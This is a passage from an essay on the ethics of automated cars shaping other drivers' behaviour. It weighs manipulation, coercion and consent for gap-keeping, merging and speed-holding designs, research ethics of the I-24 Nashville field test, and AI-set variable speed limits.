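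Not everyone accepts this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, updated 2026) points out that people commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative, even though they are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who notices a guilt trip and gives in was either coerced or acted on a bad reason. This reply keeps their definition consistent but departs from how most people use the word.

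One rival account treats manipulation as trickery, which can mean causing a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or attention to the wrong thing. Another treats it as pressure that makes refusing worse for the person but stops short of coercion. Robert Noggle tries to unite the two by arguing that both lead people into mistakes, since giving in to pressure is a weak-willed choice. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work and sees manipulation as a loose family of cases in which one person operates another like a mechanism. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to reason rather than bypass it. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) raises the related worry that people can reason well in response to a nudge and still guide themselves towards the designer's ends.

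A reviewer has to decide before philosophers agree on what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Anne Barnhill's practical approach, which is to identify the specific feature that prompted the accusation and ask whether influence of that sort is objectionable. For a car, the features to look for are concealment, the use of fear or bias, and the lack of a way to refuse.

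### Four questions for a reviewer

A manufacturer can test whether the effect depends on drivers not noticing it by telling half the drivers in a trial what the car does and why, and telling the others nothing. If the effect disappears among the informed drivers, the design relies on ignorance. Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024), in *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents*, cite research showing that a nudge works just as well when people can see it, and conclude that designers have no good reason to hide one. That may not hold for a car that drives assertively, since Sagheb and colleagues' drivers learned to get around the planner they could predict but not the one that adapted to them.

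A car's influence can be manipulative if its designer creates more fear than the danger justifies or takes advantage of a predictable error in drivers' judgment. Some fear is justified, since drivers should be afraid of a lorry drifting into their lane. Zgonnikov and colleagues' brief slowing at a left turn risks exploiting an error, because a driver who turns may be acting on a false impression of the gap. The longer slowing gives the driver a true reason to turn, because the car does arrive later. Nallur and colleagues warn that frightening people can do lasting harm, and that people who resent a nudge may do the opposite of what the designer wanted.

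The reviewer should check whether the driver can still overtake or refuse. Nallur and colleagues say that people must always be able to refuse a nudge without an artificial penalty. On a road, refusing also has to be safe. A driver who can keep going only by risking a collision has no acceptable way to refuse, and an overtaking lane doesn't help if it is full. The reviewer should therefore ask for tests in dense traffic with drivers who don't cooperate.

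A reviewer can apply a publicity test by considering whether the influence would still work if it were announced, and whether people would still accept it. Whether it would still work can mislead in both directions. The lines on Lake Shore Drive would probably still give a sense of acceleration to someone who had read about them, even though the effect bypasses the driver's judgment. A hidden speed camera would lose much of its effect if the police announced its location, yet drivers know that such cameras exist and what they are for. Whether people would accept the influence is more informative. Susser and colleagues similarly point out that people would feel manipulated if they later discovered a hidden influence. The announcement also has to reach the people it concerns, and a page on the manufacturer's website does little for a driver who can't tell which cars it describes.

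A manipulative design may still be acceptable. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Many philosophers would say that the manipulation still counts against the interrogator's method, so an open method would be better if one worked. The manufacturer of a manipulative car should likewise have to show that an open method would fail.

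### The gap-keeping car

The driver behind this car has an ordinary reason to slow down, and knowing about traffic waves wouldn't remove it. The car doesn't rely on fear, and it may even counteract the bad habit of rushing to close every gap. Hausman and Welch are more sympathetic to measures that correct flaws in people's decisions without pushing them towards a particular choice, such as cooling-off periods. The gap-keeping car doesn't quite meet that condition because it pushes drivers towards a particular speed, though they can still pass it if there is room in another lane.

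Other drivers can't see its purpose, however. The driver behind may assume that the person in front is timid or looking at a phone. This mistake makes little difference to the decision, because the choice is still to follow or to pass. If the company announced that its cars leave gaps to smooth traffic, some drivers would be annoyed, but few would feel tricked. They would have good reason to feel tricked if the company were really holding them back to give its own taxis a clear road ahead. The car's movements could be identical in both cases, but the secret purpose would make the influence manipulative in the second, as with the health warnings.

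The gap-keeping car is therefore not manipulative as long as its published purpose is the real one. A sign on the back would let the people the car affects see that purpose, but it might also alert impatient drivers to a gap they could cut into.

### The merging car

The merging car is much harder to defend, at least in the version that edges over because its planner predicts that the driver will brake. If the car would complete the merge whatever the driver did, the driver's fear is accurate and braking is the only acceptable option, so this is coercion by the threat of a crash. If the car would pull back at the last moment, as a safe car should, this prevents a crash but replaces coercion with deception. The threat is then partly a bluff, like the manager's threat to fire people when she has no power to do so. The more reliably the car retreats, the more its influence depends on drivers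 not knowing that it will.

Drivers often make room out of politeness, and edging over is a normal way to ask for space. A better design would make the request in a way the other driver can refuse. The car could signal, stay within its own lane, leave enough room for the other driver to carry on safely, and cross the line only once that driver has eased off. The company could openly say that its cars signal and wait for someone to make room, but it would find it hard to admit that they move over when they expect somebody to be too scared not to brake. With the polite design, the car's own passengers will sometimes wait longer in dense traffic.

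Predicting how individual drivers will react makes the problem worse. A planner that probes drivers to see who eases off may then use the result against those who do. Susser and colleagues say that an influence can be manipulative without targeting anyone in particular, but that it is more worrying the more closely it targets a person's weaknesses. Consideration for others isn't a weakness in the usual sense. A considerate driver who sees a car that needs space and makes room has reasoned well. But if the planner chose that driver over a better gap because considerate people give way, it has exploited the driver's good reasoning, which is close to what Renzo and Parmer describe.

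The manufacturer may object that nobody programmed the car to frighten people. This could well be true, since Sadigh and colleagues' planner influenced drivers even when it wasn't given that goal. It would be a good defence under Susser and colleagues' definition, which requires someone to have intended the influence to be hidden. Other philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy set a lower bar. For Marcia Baron, it is enough to want one's own way and be reckless about how one gets it. For Michael Klenk, it is enough not to care whether the influence gives people good reasons. Their standards suit vehicle approval better. Sadigh and colleagues' result has been public since 2016, so a company that never checked its own planner for such influence can't claim to be surprised by it.

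Susser and colleagues recommend judging "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A reviewer can judge these from the planner's design and test results, without having to prove what went on in any driver's mind.

### The speed-holding car

The driver behind a car that simply stays at the speed limit can see what it is doing and may well resent it. The concern is coercion, which depends on whether the driver can pass. If the next lane is clear, the car exerts some pressure at most. On a narrow road where overtaking is impossible, the driver can only follow. Two of these cars side by side could have the same effect on a motorway, even though one alone would leave room to pass. The designer of a fleet therefore has to consider the combined effect of its cars.

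*Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* (Santoni de Sio and Fossa, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of autonomy that help explain what the driver loses: control over driving decisions such as speeding and overtaking, the freedom to pursue a good life through mobility, and the opportunity to influence transport policy. The paper mostly discusses people inside automated vehicles, such as the user of a speed-control system that can't be overridden even in an emergency. The speed-holding car can impose a similar limit on someone in a different vehicle, such as a parent rushing an injured child to hospital, who has no override button and can't explain the emergency to the car in front.

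Santoni de Sio and Fossa don't regard every loss of control over driving as a threat to autonomy, and a driver who wants to speed for fun has a weak complaint. A driver who wants to overtake lawfully has a stronger one, because drivers normally decide for themselves when to do that. The automated vehicle may hold its speed, but it shouldn't change lanes to block someone or accelerate while they are trying to pass.

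It also matters whether the car adjusts its speed to the person behind. If it does, that driver sees only that the car has slowed down and cannot know that their own driving was the reason. Secretly choosing a speed to change one person's behaviour is much closer to manipulation than holding a constant speed, which is at worst an open obstruction.

### If all driving influences other people

One objection is that human drivers already do all this. They edge into gaps, slow down to discourage tailgaters and force others to brake. Even a driver with no such intentions affects the cars behind. Defenders of nudges make a similar point about cafeterias, which have to put some food at eye level.

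Hausman and Welch accept part of this objection. They say that shaping a choice must be permissible when nobody can avoid it, but that calculated shaping still imposes one person's will on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection's limits with a man riding to a job interview on a train so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. The fact that he couldn't avoid bumping into people doesn't excuse pushing his rival off the train.

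The objection therefore works for the gap-keeping car but not for the merging car, which could have waited or signaled for space. The gap-keeping car has to follow at some distance, and nobody can reasonably complain that its designer chose a rule that weakens traffic waves over one that strengthens them.

People who reject the objection altogether reply that a fleet differs from a human driver because it influences people by design, at scale and using a model of how they react. But a person who pushes into a gap also does it on purpose, so design alone doesn't distinguish the two. Other drivers call that person a bully, so the comparison does little to justify the merging car's behavior.

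Scale matters because a fleet can close off options that a single car leaves open, and drivers can learn from it to give way whenever a car drifts towards them. Repetition alone, however, doesn't make an innocent manoeuvre manipulative. A company can also publish the rule its cars follow and correct it across the whole fleet at once, which nobody can do with the habits of a million drivers.

The most important difference is the car's model of the driver. People also predict each other's behaviour, but on roughly equal terms, often by watching the other driver's face. A driverless car has no face to watch, and its planner may have learned from the reactions of thousands of people. Susser and colleagues rely on this kind of targeting when they answer the claim that outside influences shape all our choices. Their answer is a good one for a planner that estimates what a particular driver will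 do, but it doesn't apply to the gap-keeping car, which makes no such estimate.

A good cause doesn't settle the matter either. Borenstein and Arkin (2015), in *Robotic Nudges*, consider companion robots that encourage their owners to care more about other people. One might tap a parent who is busy working, to draw attention to a child who has been watching television alone for hours. They point out that this goes beyond paternalism, which is already controversial, because the nudge is meant to benefit someone other than the person nudged. They leave open whether it is acceptable, but warn that behaviour we allow between people isn't automatically acceptable from a robot. A designer can control a robot's behaviour more precisely than one person can control another's. The relationship matters too. A parent may offer a child a reward for behaving well, but a stranger usually shouldn't, and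 an automated car has no prior relationship with nearly all the people it encounters.

Borenstein and Arkin compare robots whose owners must switch the nudging on, robots whose owners can switch it off, and robots that offer "no way out". People can still refuse to buy or use a robot of the last kind. A driver stuck behind a speed-holding car doesn't have that choice, because somebody else bought the car.

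## Deciding whether the burden is justified without consent

Suppose a reviewer has no objection to how the gap-keeping car works. Its purpose is public, it frightens nobody, and drivers can pass it when there is room. It still makes some drivers lose time, and nobody can ask every driver on a motorway for permission. Consent would have let those drivers refuse. Without it, a reviewer needs another justification that shows why the drivers who lose out have no good complaint.

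### Why a total gain isn't enough

A company defending its cars will probably point to the net gain across all drivers. In an invented case, one gap-keeping car affects twenty-one drivers every morning. Twenty of them save 5 cents of fuel each. The other gets stuck behind the gap and arrives two minutes late, which costs 50 cents if an hour is worth $15. Together, the drivers gain 50 cents a morning.

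Over 210 working mornings, the delay might always affect the same person, such as a lorry driver with a fixed shift who can't easily change lanes, or it might affect different drivers, so that each is late ten times.

| Over 210 mornings | The lorry driver is always late | Drivers take turns being late |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry driver | loses $105 (seven hours) | gains $5 |
| Each of the other twenty | gains $10.50 | gains $5 |
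| All twenty-one together | gain $105 | gain $105 |

The total is the same either way, so a reviewer can't use it to choose between the two arrangements. The philosopher John Rawls objected that adding up gains and losses like this treats many people as if they were one. One person can sensibly lose two minutes on Monday to save more on Tuesday, but the lorry driver never gets the later saving. Economists sometimes reply that the winners could compensate the loser. This would cost each of the twenty 2.5 cents a morning, and they would still come out ahead. But nobody collects that money, so the lorry driver still loses seven hours without compensation.

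The burden could also be danger. Suppose other cars cut into the gap, and the driver behind it faces an extra 1 in 10 million chance of a serious crash per trip. If such a crash is as bad as losing $5 million, the average loss is again 50 cents per trip and every total stays the same. A lorry driver who always bore this risk would face a chance of about 1 in 48,000 each year, compared with 1 in a million for each driver if they took turns.

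With these chances, a manufacturer that sells 50,000 such cars should expect about one serious crash a year, even though the risk from each car looks negligible. Johannes Himmelreich's *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) makes a related point about scale. It argues that ordinary traffic situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with a limited view or turning left across oncoming traffic, deserve more attention than dramatic crash dilemmas. A manufacturer decides in advance how every car it sells will handle these situations, whereas a human driver decides on the spot.

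A ban on all uncompensated burdens would go too far, however. Anyone who joins a motorway at eight in the morning slows other people down and slightly endangers them, so the ban would stop everyone from driving.

### Preventing harm that drivers do to each other

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain people against their will only to prevent harm to others. The speed-holding car fits this principle well because speeding drivers endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Those drivers have little ground to demand a veto over a measure that protects the people they endanger.

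In *Automated cars meet human drivers* (2018), Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids similarly argue that if automated cars become much safer than human drivers, people who keep driving themselves may owe others extra precautions, such as technology that limits their speed. They also warn that people and automated cars form expectations about each other differently, which can cause crashes. A car that keeps to the limit while everyone around it goes faster may surprise the driver coming up behind. It also restrains only whoever happens to be behind it, whereas a speed limiter fitted to every car would treat all speeding drivers alike.

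The argument is much weaker for stop-and-go waves. Drivers in a dense line harm each other, because each magnifies the slowdown a little, but nobody has done anything wrong. Preventing harm usually means restraining the person who causes it, but here the driver who ends up late may be the one who brakes most gently and so adds least to the slowdown.

A defender could reply that quarantine restricts people who are infectious through no fault of their own, which shows that restraint doesn't require blame. But quarantine restricts the source of the danger, and only when the disease is serious. In the invented case, the harm is 5 cents of fuel per driver. Preventing that can't justify making an innocent person late, even if drivers take turns being delayed, let alone putting someone at risk of a crash. The defender's argument would be stronger if smoother traffic also prevented collisions, which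 the company would have to show with data on crashes or hard braking.

### Fair play in a shared scheme

H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher, proposed a different basis for obligation in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). When people restrict their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Someone who relies on other people to queue and then pushes in treats them unfairly, even without having promised to queue. Rawls later added that the scheme must be just and that the person must have willingly accepted its benefits.

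Robert Nozick attacked this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a story about a neighbourhood that sets up a public-address system. Each resident spends a day running it, and you have enjoyed listening from your window. Nozick argues that you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, because people can't put you in their debt just by giving you something you didn't ask for. The drivers behind a gap-keeping car are in much the same position, because they can't decline the smoother traffic and may not notice it.

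George Klosko, a political theorist, replies that some public goods are so important that we may presume everyone wants them. People owe their share of national defence, for instance, even though they never had a chance to turn it down. Basic traffic rules are probably that important, but saving 5 cents of fuel isn't.

On Hart's account, people owe restraint to those who have restrained themselves. This is also hard to apply to the invented case, because the twenty drivers who save fuel drove as usual while somebody else's software improved their journey. A defender could answer that the relevant scheme is road use as a whole, in which people do queue, give way and keep to limits for each other's sake. This answer works reasonably well if drivers take turns being late, because each one benefits on 200 mornings and is late on ten. It doesn't work for the lorry driver, who always bears the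 burden and never benefits.

The fair play objection applies more clearly to the merging car. Merging works because drivers let each other in, and a car that pushes in without ever making room for others exploits that habit. A manufacturer could check for this by counting how often its cars give way and how often other drivers give way to them.

### Risk within a fair system

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. Nobody could drive if that right had no exceptions, so he asks when exceptions are justified. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he answers that people may be exposed to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, but they all get to travel. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), he adds that people should have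 as much influence over their exposure as everyone in their position could have without losing the benefits.

The scheme meets this condition in only one column of the table. It passes when drivers take turns being late, because each ends the year $5 better off. It fails when the lorry driver is always late, and would still fail if the other twenty drivers saved ten times as much.

The danger version is harder to judge. If drivers take turns, each saves $10 of fuel a year in return for a one-in-a-million chance of a serious crash. This is an advantage only for people who would accept the trade, and pricing a serious crash at $5 million assumes that they would. A motorcyclist, who would probably be hurt much worse in the same collision, has good reason to refuse. A visitor who drives the road once gains about 2.4 cents on average, but one visitor in twenty-one will bear the burden, with no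 later trips to make up for it.

Critics can object that whether a burden is justified depends on what counts as the system. Driving as a whole benefits almost everybody, so a company that counted all of it could defend nearly any burden. But almost no burden would be justified if the system were a single manoeuvre, because somebody usually loses. The best reply is that the system should include only what the designer proposes to add. People already had the benefits of driving before the gap-keeping car arrived, so those benefits can't justify the extra burden.

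The designer then has to find out whether the people who bear the burden also get the benefit. *Traffic Smoothing Using Explicit Local Controllers* reports that the smoothing behind its single controlled car on I-24 was strongest over the first 200 to 400 metres, and that speed swings returned at around 600 metres. A driver a kilometre back could therefore share the delay without getting a smoother journey.

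### Agreeing by using the road

John Locke wrote in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people tacitly consent to a country's laws merely by travelling freely on its highways. A manufacturer could similarly argue that anyone who enters a motorway accepts the other vehicles on it, including those that drive slowly or leave long gaps.

David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when the alternative is to jump into the sea. Drivers have more choice than that, but often not much. About 175,000 cars a day use I-24 at Antioch, where the Nashville test took place, according to NewsChannel 5's *An MRI for traffic*. Many of those drivers have to be at work by a fixed time and have no comparable route.

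Defenders can appeal to what reasonable drivers would agree to instead of what drivers have agreed to. Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all. It may show that an arrangement is fair, but then the justification is its fairness rather than the drivers' agreement, and the reviewer returns to Hansson's question.

The one sensible use of presumed agreement is to identify what drivers already expect from each other. *Medium-scale to large-scale implementation of cyber-physical human experiments in live traffic* (McQuade, Denaro and colleagues, 2022) describes a small pilot on I-24 in 2021. In the drive it analyses, the controlled cars mostly kept a time gap of 2.7 to 3 seconds. Many careful people drive like that, and they don't need permission from the driver behind. An extra gap of 12 seconds is well outside normal driving in heavy traffic, so it needs some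 other justification.

On this view, an occasional two-minute delay in the invented case is acceptable, since slow traffic is part of using a road. The crash risk is harder to excuse, because drivers expect others to avoid adding danger where they can. Using a road also doesn't mean agreeing to be late every morning so that other people can save fuel.

### What people say they would accept

Surveys can't supply consent, but they can test claims about what reasonable people would agree to. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed people in Germany an automated car driving between two other road users. Participants used a slider with 99 positions to choose where the car should drive. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision, and moving towards either road user made the car more likely to hit that one. Krügel and Uhl asked participants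 to assume that a collision would kill everyone involved.

Participants put the automated car almost exactly in the middle when each neighbouring car held one person. When one neighbouring car held more people than the other, participants generally moved the automated car towards the one with fewer. The shift was small, about two positions for each step up in the passenger ratio. Participants did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the automated car, even though leaving the middle raised their own chance of dying. In a follow-up test, 50 of 57 people correctly identified the safest position for themselves, so most seem to have understood that they were accepting more risk.

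Krügel and Uhl conclude that people will accept some risk for the benefit of others. But participants who moved the car also put more risk on the lone driver next to it, and nobody answered the survey as that driver, who is in the same position as the lorry driver in the invented case. The survey therefore shows that many people would shift some risk onto one person to protect several, but it is much weaker evidence of whether that person would agree.

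Krügel and Uhl suggest that software trained on the judgments of a representative sample could be a way to build consensus about risk. But an average of other people's preferences doesn't show that the person at risk has agreed. The sample was also less representative than it first appears, because only 1,807 of the 4,104 people who started answered both comprehension questions correctly and stayed in the study.

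Earlier American surveys found less willingness to make sacrifices. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports surveys from 2015 about unavoidable crashes. In one survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy a car that would make such a sacrifice. The median rating was 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs.

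Krügel and Uhl think this conflict may be weaker when the danger is a small risk instead of certain death. That is plausible, but they asked where a car should drive, not which car people would buy, and in the American surveys the conflict appeared mainly when people thought about buying. Neither Krügel and Uhl nor the American surveys asked about losing time so that strangers could save fuel. A company that wants to claim public support for wave damping should ask people who often drive behind its cars about that trade-off, and tell them how often they would lose time.

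In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 researchers and industry specialists about a more ordinary situation. The interviewees watched a video of an automated car stuck behind a cyclist. The passenger is in a hurry and the oncoming lane is empty, but a double yellow line forbids crossing into it.

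Only one expert, a specialist in automated vehicle law, explicitly said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others thought it should overtake despite the line. Some pointed out that a car following closely can make a cyclist anxious, and that holding up traffic can frustrate people and create new risks. Predictions about what would happen often relied on personal motives such as getting to work on time, while views about what should happen relied more on shared interests such as road safety and emissions.

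The interviews produced thirteen kinds of reason for an automated car's behaviour, including fairness, comfort, safety and public acceptance. Consent wasn't among them, perhaps because the experts took for granted that road users don't ask each other's permission. They regarded safety as non-negotiable, which suggests that they would treat the delay and the crash risk in the invented case very differently, even though the totals are the same. But Suryana and colleagues didn't interview the experts as cyclists and mostly asked them what the car would do and why, so the answers are a poor guide to what the people affected would accept.

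### When a commuter becomes a research subject

The same questions arise, with legal consequences, when researchers test these cars among the public. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018) note in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* that researchers have suggested the 1978 Belmont Report as a starting point for AI that tries to influence behaviour. The report's principles, which underlie the US rules on human research, are that researchers should respect people's autonomy, make sure that benefits outweigh risks, and share both fairly. A net collective benefit addresses only the second principle.

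The rules, known as the Common Rule, apply to research that certain federal departments and agencies conduct or fund. A person becomes a human subject if, for example, a researcher obtains information about them through an "intervention" and then studies that information. Interventions include physical procedures, such as taking blood, and changing a person's surroundings for research purposes.

Sending specially controlled cars into public traffic to see how other people's driving changes looks very much like an intervention, whereas simply filming anonymous traffic isn't one. Leaving out number plates doesn't by itself take the study outside the definition, because this part of it doesn't require the information to identify anyone. The information does have to be about a person, though, and a team that averages thousands of short vehicle tracks could reasonably argue that it is studying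 traffic. That argument is much weaker for a test of the merging car, which would record how one particular driver reacted.

Counting commuters as subjects wouldn't necessarily mean getting a signature from each of them. An ethics board may waive consent if:

- the study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the risks of daily life or routine examinations
- the researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver
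- they couldn't practicably use anonymous information instead, if the study uses identifiable private information
- the waiver won't harm the subjects' rights or welfare
- subjects receive further information afterwards, where appropriate.

A test of the gap-keeping car could probably meet these conditions, provided smaller trials had shown few dangerous cut-ins. A research team could not get signed consent from 175,000 drivers a day.

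The merging car would have more trouble. If its developers could call the risk no greater than usual because commuters meet pushy drivers every day, researchers could add almost any danger that roads already contain. The developers could avoid needing a waiver by using drivers who have agreed to take part. *A Cooperative Freeway Merge Assistance System using Connected Vehicles* (2018) describes such a test on Interstate 26 in Tennessee. Two participants drove on the motorway while a third timed an entry from the ramp to create a possible conflict with one of them. The university's ethics board approved the experiment, and the researchers say they needed this approval because the drivers were human subjects.

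### Who agreed to the Nashville test

The people who drove the 100 cars on I-24 knew the study's purpose when they volunteered. In *Volunteer drivers needed for first-of-its-kind research project* (2022), Vanderbilt University sought up to 150 local drivers for a study of whether specially equipped vehicles could smooth traffic and save fuel. It offered $100 a day for mornings of "standard driving maneuvers", after up to three hours of training. Applicants had to be at least 18, hold a licence and feel comfortable on motorways, and the university could check their driving records.

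*Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) reports that drivers practised their route and attended a safety briefing every morning. Before each driver set off, a professor repeated the instructions and asked whether they felt comfortable and had any questions. The instructions put safety ahead of everything else, including switching on the cruise control. This is good evidence of informed agreement, although the advertisement doesn't reproduce a consent form.

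Commuters had no such conversation, and there were far more of them. *Traffic Smoothing Using Explicit Local Controllers* gives an expected ratio of 30 to 100 human-driven vehicles for each controlled one. Commuters could have learned about the test from public announcements. Four days before it began, Vanderbilt University's *World’s largest open-track traffic experiment being conducted in Nashville Nov. 14–18* (2022) gave the dates, the hours, the stretch of road and the car models. It also explained that one such car had changed how twenty others drove on a closed track. During the week, NewsChannel 5 told viewers that the cars carried brightly coloured numbers and that the roadside cameras didn't record number plates.

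Anyone who saw these notices could have left home later or taken another road, but neither notice mentions signs along the motorway, a way to opt out or a number to call about a problem. The Nashville commuters had never agreed to take part, although they could have found out the experiment's purpose. Drivers in the earlier ring experiment had agreed to take part but, according to *Traffic Smoothing Using Explicit Local Controllers*, did not know its goals.

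The public record is less clear about ethics review. Vanderbilt's two notices, NewsChannel 5's report, and McQuade and colleagues' account of the 2021 pilot don't mention one. A board may still have examined the plans, since press notices often leave such things out, but these accounts don't show whether a board counted commuters as subjects or waived their consent. The question was relevant because Vanderbilt's announcement names the National Science Foundation and the US Departments of Energy and Transportation as funders, and all three have adopted the Common Rule.

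The team took practical steps to protect other drivers. Ameli and colleagues explain that they used two routes because a single loop would have added about 176 vehicles an hour at a traffic light where 355 normally turned left. They also simulated the road with and without the 100 cars to check that the extra traffic wouldn't significantly worsen conditions, even if people drove all the cars normally. In the 2021 pilot, police had stopped traffic at a stop sign and two sets of lights so that eleven research cars could stay together. The drivers who waited there had no choice either, but they could at least see which cars were delaying them.

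These steps dealt mainly with preventing crashes and queues, as road researchers' protections for the public usually do. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024), a German study on public roads, used an approved consent form for its drivers and relied on strict observance of traffic law to keep everyone else safe. That is reasonable when a study only records how its own participants drive. Researchers who intend to change how strangers drive should give their ethics board an estimate of what those strangers may lose, and later publish how many of them incurred those losses.

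The Common Rule generally does not cover a manufacturer that pays for its own trial or releases the same software as an ordinary update, although the driver behind the car would notice no difference from a trial that the rule does cover.

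## Comparing it with open traffic control by road authorities

Before a manufacturer slows other drivers to improve traffic for everyone, a reviewer should ask whether the road authority could do the same with variable speed limits, which it shows on electronic signs and changes as traffic changes. These limits apply to everyone on the road. Whether they can replace the gap-keeping car depends on how well they damp traffic waves and how many drivers obey them.

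### How a lower limit shrinks a wave

A stop-and-go wave keeps its length when cars join the back as fast as they leave the front, so slowing the traffic behind it should make it shrink. Suppose a lane holds 20 cars per kilometre, all moving at 90 km/h, so 1,800 cars an hour pass any point. If a new limit slows them all to 60 km/h at once, there are still 20 cars in each kilometre, but only 1,200 an hour pass, so fewer cars reach the wave than leave it.

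The road must then carry the cars that the limit held back. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) explains that traffic can flow out of a wave at 25–30% below the road's capacity, so removing the wave recovers that capacity. The review expects this only for an isolated wave with fast-moving traffic on both sides. Where several waves follow one another in dense traffic, little lost capacity can be recovered, and slowing the cars behind may create another queue.

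Dutch researchers tested the idea on 14 kilometres of the A12 motorway and published the results in 2010. Their system, SPECIALIST, used more than 20 overhead signs. When it detected a suitable wave, it worked out a complete schedule of speed limits that it couldn't revise as traffic changed. According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, it resolved nearly 80% of waves when active. But He and colleagues report that only about half its activations were for isolated waves, with the rest for other kinds of jam. If the 80% covers only isolated waves, SPECIALIST resolved one in about 40% of its activations.

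The lower limits also caused new waves where fast traffic caught up with the slowed traffic. These largely disappeared once the team aimed for a lower density of cars in the slowed stretch. He and colleagues think this may still be the only road test of a strategy designed to remove fully developed waves. The evidence that signs can remove them is encouraging, but it comes from one motorway.

### Sixty-seven signs on I-24

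Tennessee's transport department switched on 67 sets of overhead speed-limit signs along 17 miles of I-24 on 20 June 2023, seven months after the 100-car test. Simple rules set the limits until 8 March 2024, when software trained by reinforcement learning replaced the rules. Slides from Vanderbilt University (2024) describe the limits as "legally enforceable", so the AI openly influences the speed of about 160,000 vehicles a day through a public authority.

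Every 30 seconds, the software chooses 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each sign. It uses the traffic speed and occupancy (how much of the time vehicles cover a sensor) near that sign and at the next sensor upstream, along with the limit it has just chosen for the next sign down the road. It therefore starts with the sign farthest along and works backwards. Zhang and colleagues trained it in a simulation of seven miles of I-24, with the reward

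$$r = w_a r_a + w_s r_s + w_m r_m$$

where the weights $w$ set how much each term counts. The first term penalises a high limit in congestion, the second favours a smooth reduction in limits before a queue, and the third favours high limits when traffic allows them. The team assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey, though each of those would also hold back the cars behind.

Fixed rules then constrain what the signs can show:

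- A limit can be at most 10 mph higher than the one on the next sign, so drivers approaching a queue see 60, 50, 40, 30.
- It should stay close to the speed at which traffic is already moving.
- It can't exceed the legal maximum for that stretch, which is 55 or 65 mph in places.
- No single sign may show a higher limit than both its neighbours, so 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50.

The second rule matters most here. If the software picks 30 mph while traffic is moving at 47 and the next sign shows 50, the system rounds the traffic speed up and posts 50. Traffic managers wanted limits they could easily explain to motorists, and Zhang and colleagues accept that this excludes "more exotic wave dissipation designs". The correction applies only when the software picks 30, or picks 70 in heavy traffic, so a limit in between can still be well below the traffic speed. But the system is mainly meant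 to warn drivers about slow traffic ahead, whereas the Dutch system was meant to reduce the flow of cars into a wave.

A manufacturer could fairly object that the I-24 signs don't do what the gap-keeping car does, but that is partly because of the authority's own policy. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) estimates that ideal speed limits could have removed 1,234 of the 2,107 vehicle-hours of delay in a set of I-24 traffic data. That estimate comes from a model of the best possible control, and real drivers would reduce the delay by less.

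The learned policy made about 34 million decisions in its first six months. Zhang and colleagues say that it ran up to 98% of the time without correction, but that figure excludes the signs with lower maximum limits and includes quiet hours, when the correct speed limit is usually 70 mph. In the eastbound rush hour, the fixed rules overrode about 13% of decisions, even with those signs excluded. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* put the one-year total at 70 million decisions affecting 55 million trips.

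### Safer queues, but longer ones

The learned system warns drivers of slow traffic more reliably than the old rules did. On 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, it showed 30 mph in 88.6% of the cases where a driver was about to meet traffic slower than that. The old rules, running in the background on the same data, would have done so in 74.4%. False warnings stayed below 2% for both. When the team evaluated the new system with the same roadside radar it used to choose limits, its success rate appeared to be 98%, but more detailed camera data showed 88.6%. This difference is a good reason for reviewers to evaluate any system with data from sensors other than its own.

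The crash results are less clear. Zhang and colleagues compare the year before the signs were introduced with the year after. Crashes at times when the signs were showing reduced limits, or would have been, fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. Crashes at other times rose from 23.6 to 26.5. The total barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3, while traffic grew by 6.6%. The 26% reduction in their abstract seems to come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise. The US Department of Transportation's summary, *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), attributes a 14% drop in crashes on the whole corridor to the system, which is also wrong. The learned policy also wasn't yet controlling the signs for more than eight of the twelve months after they were introduced.

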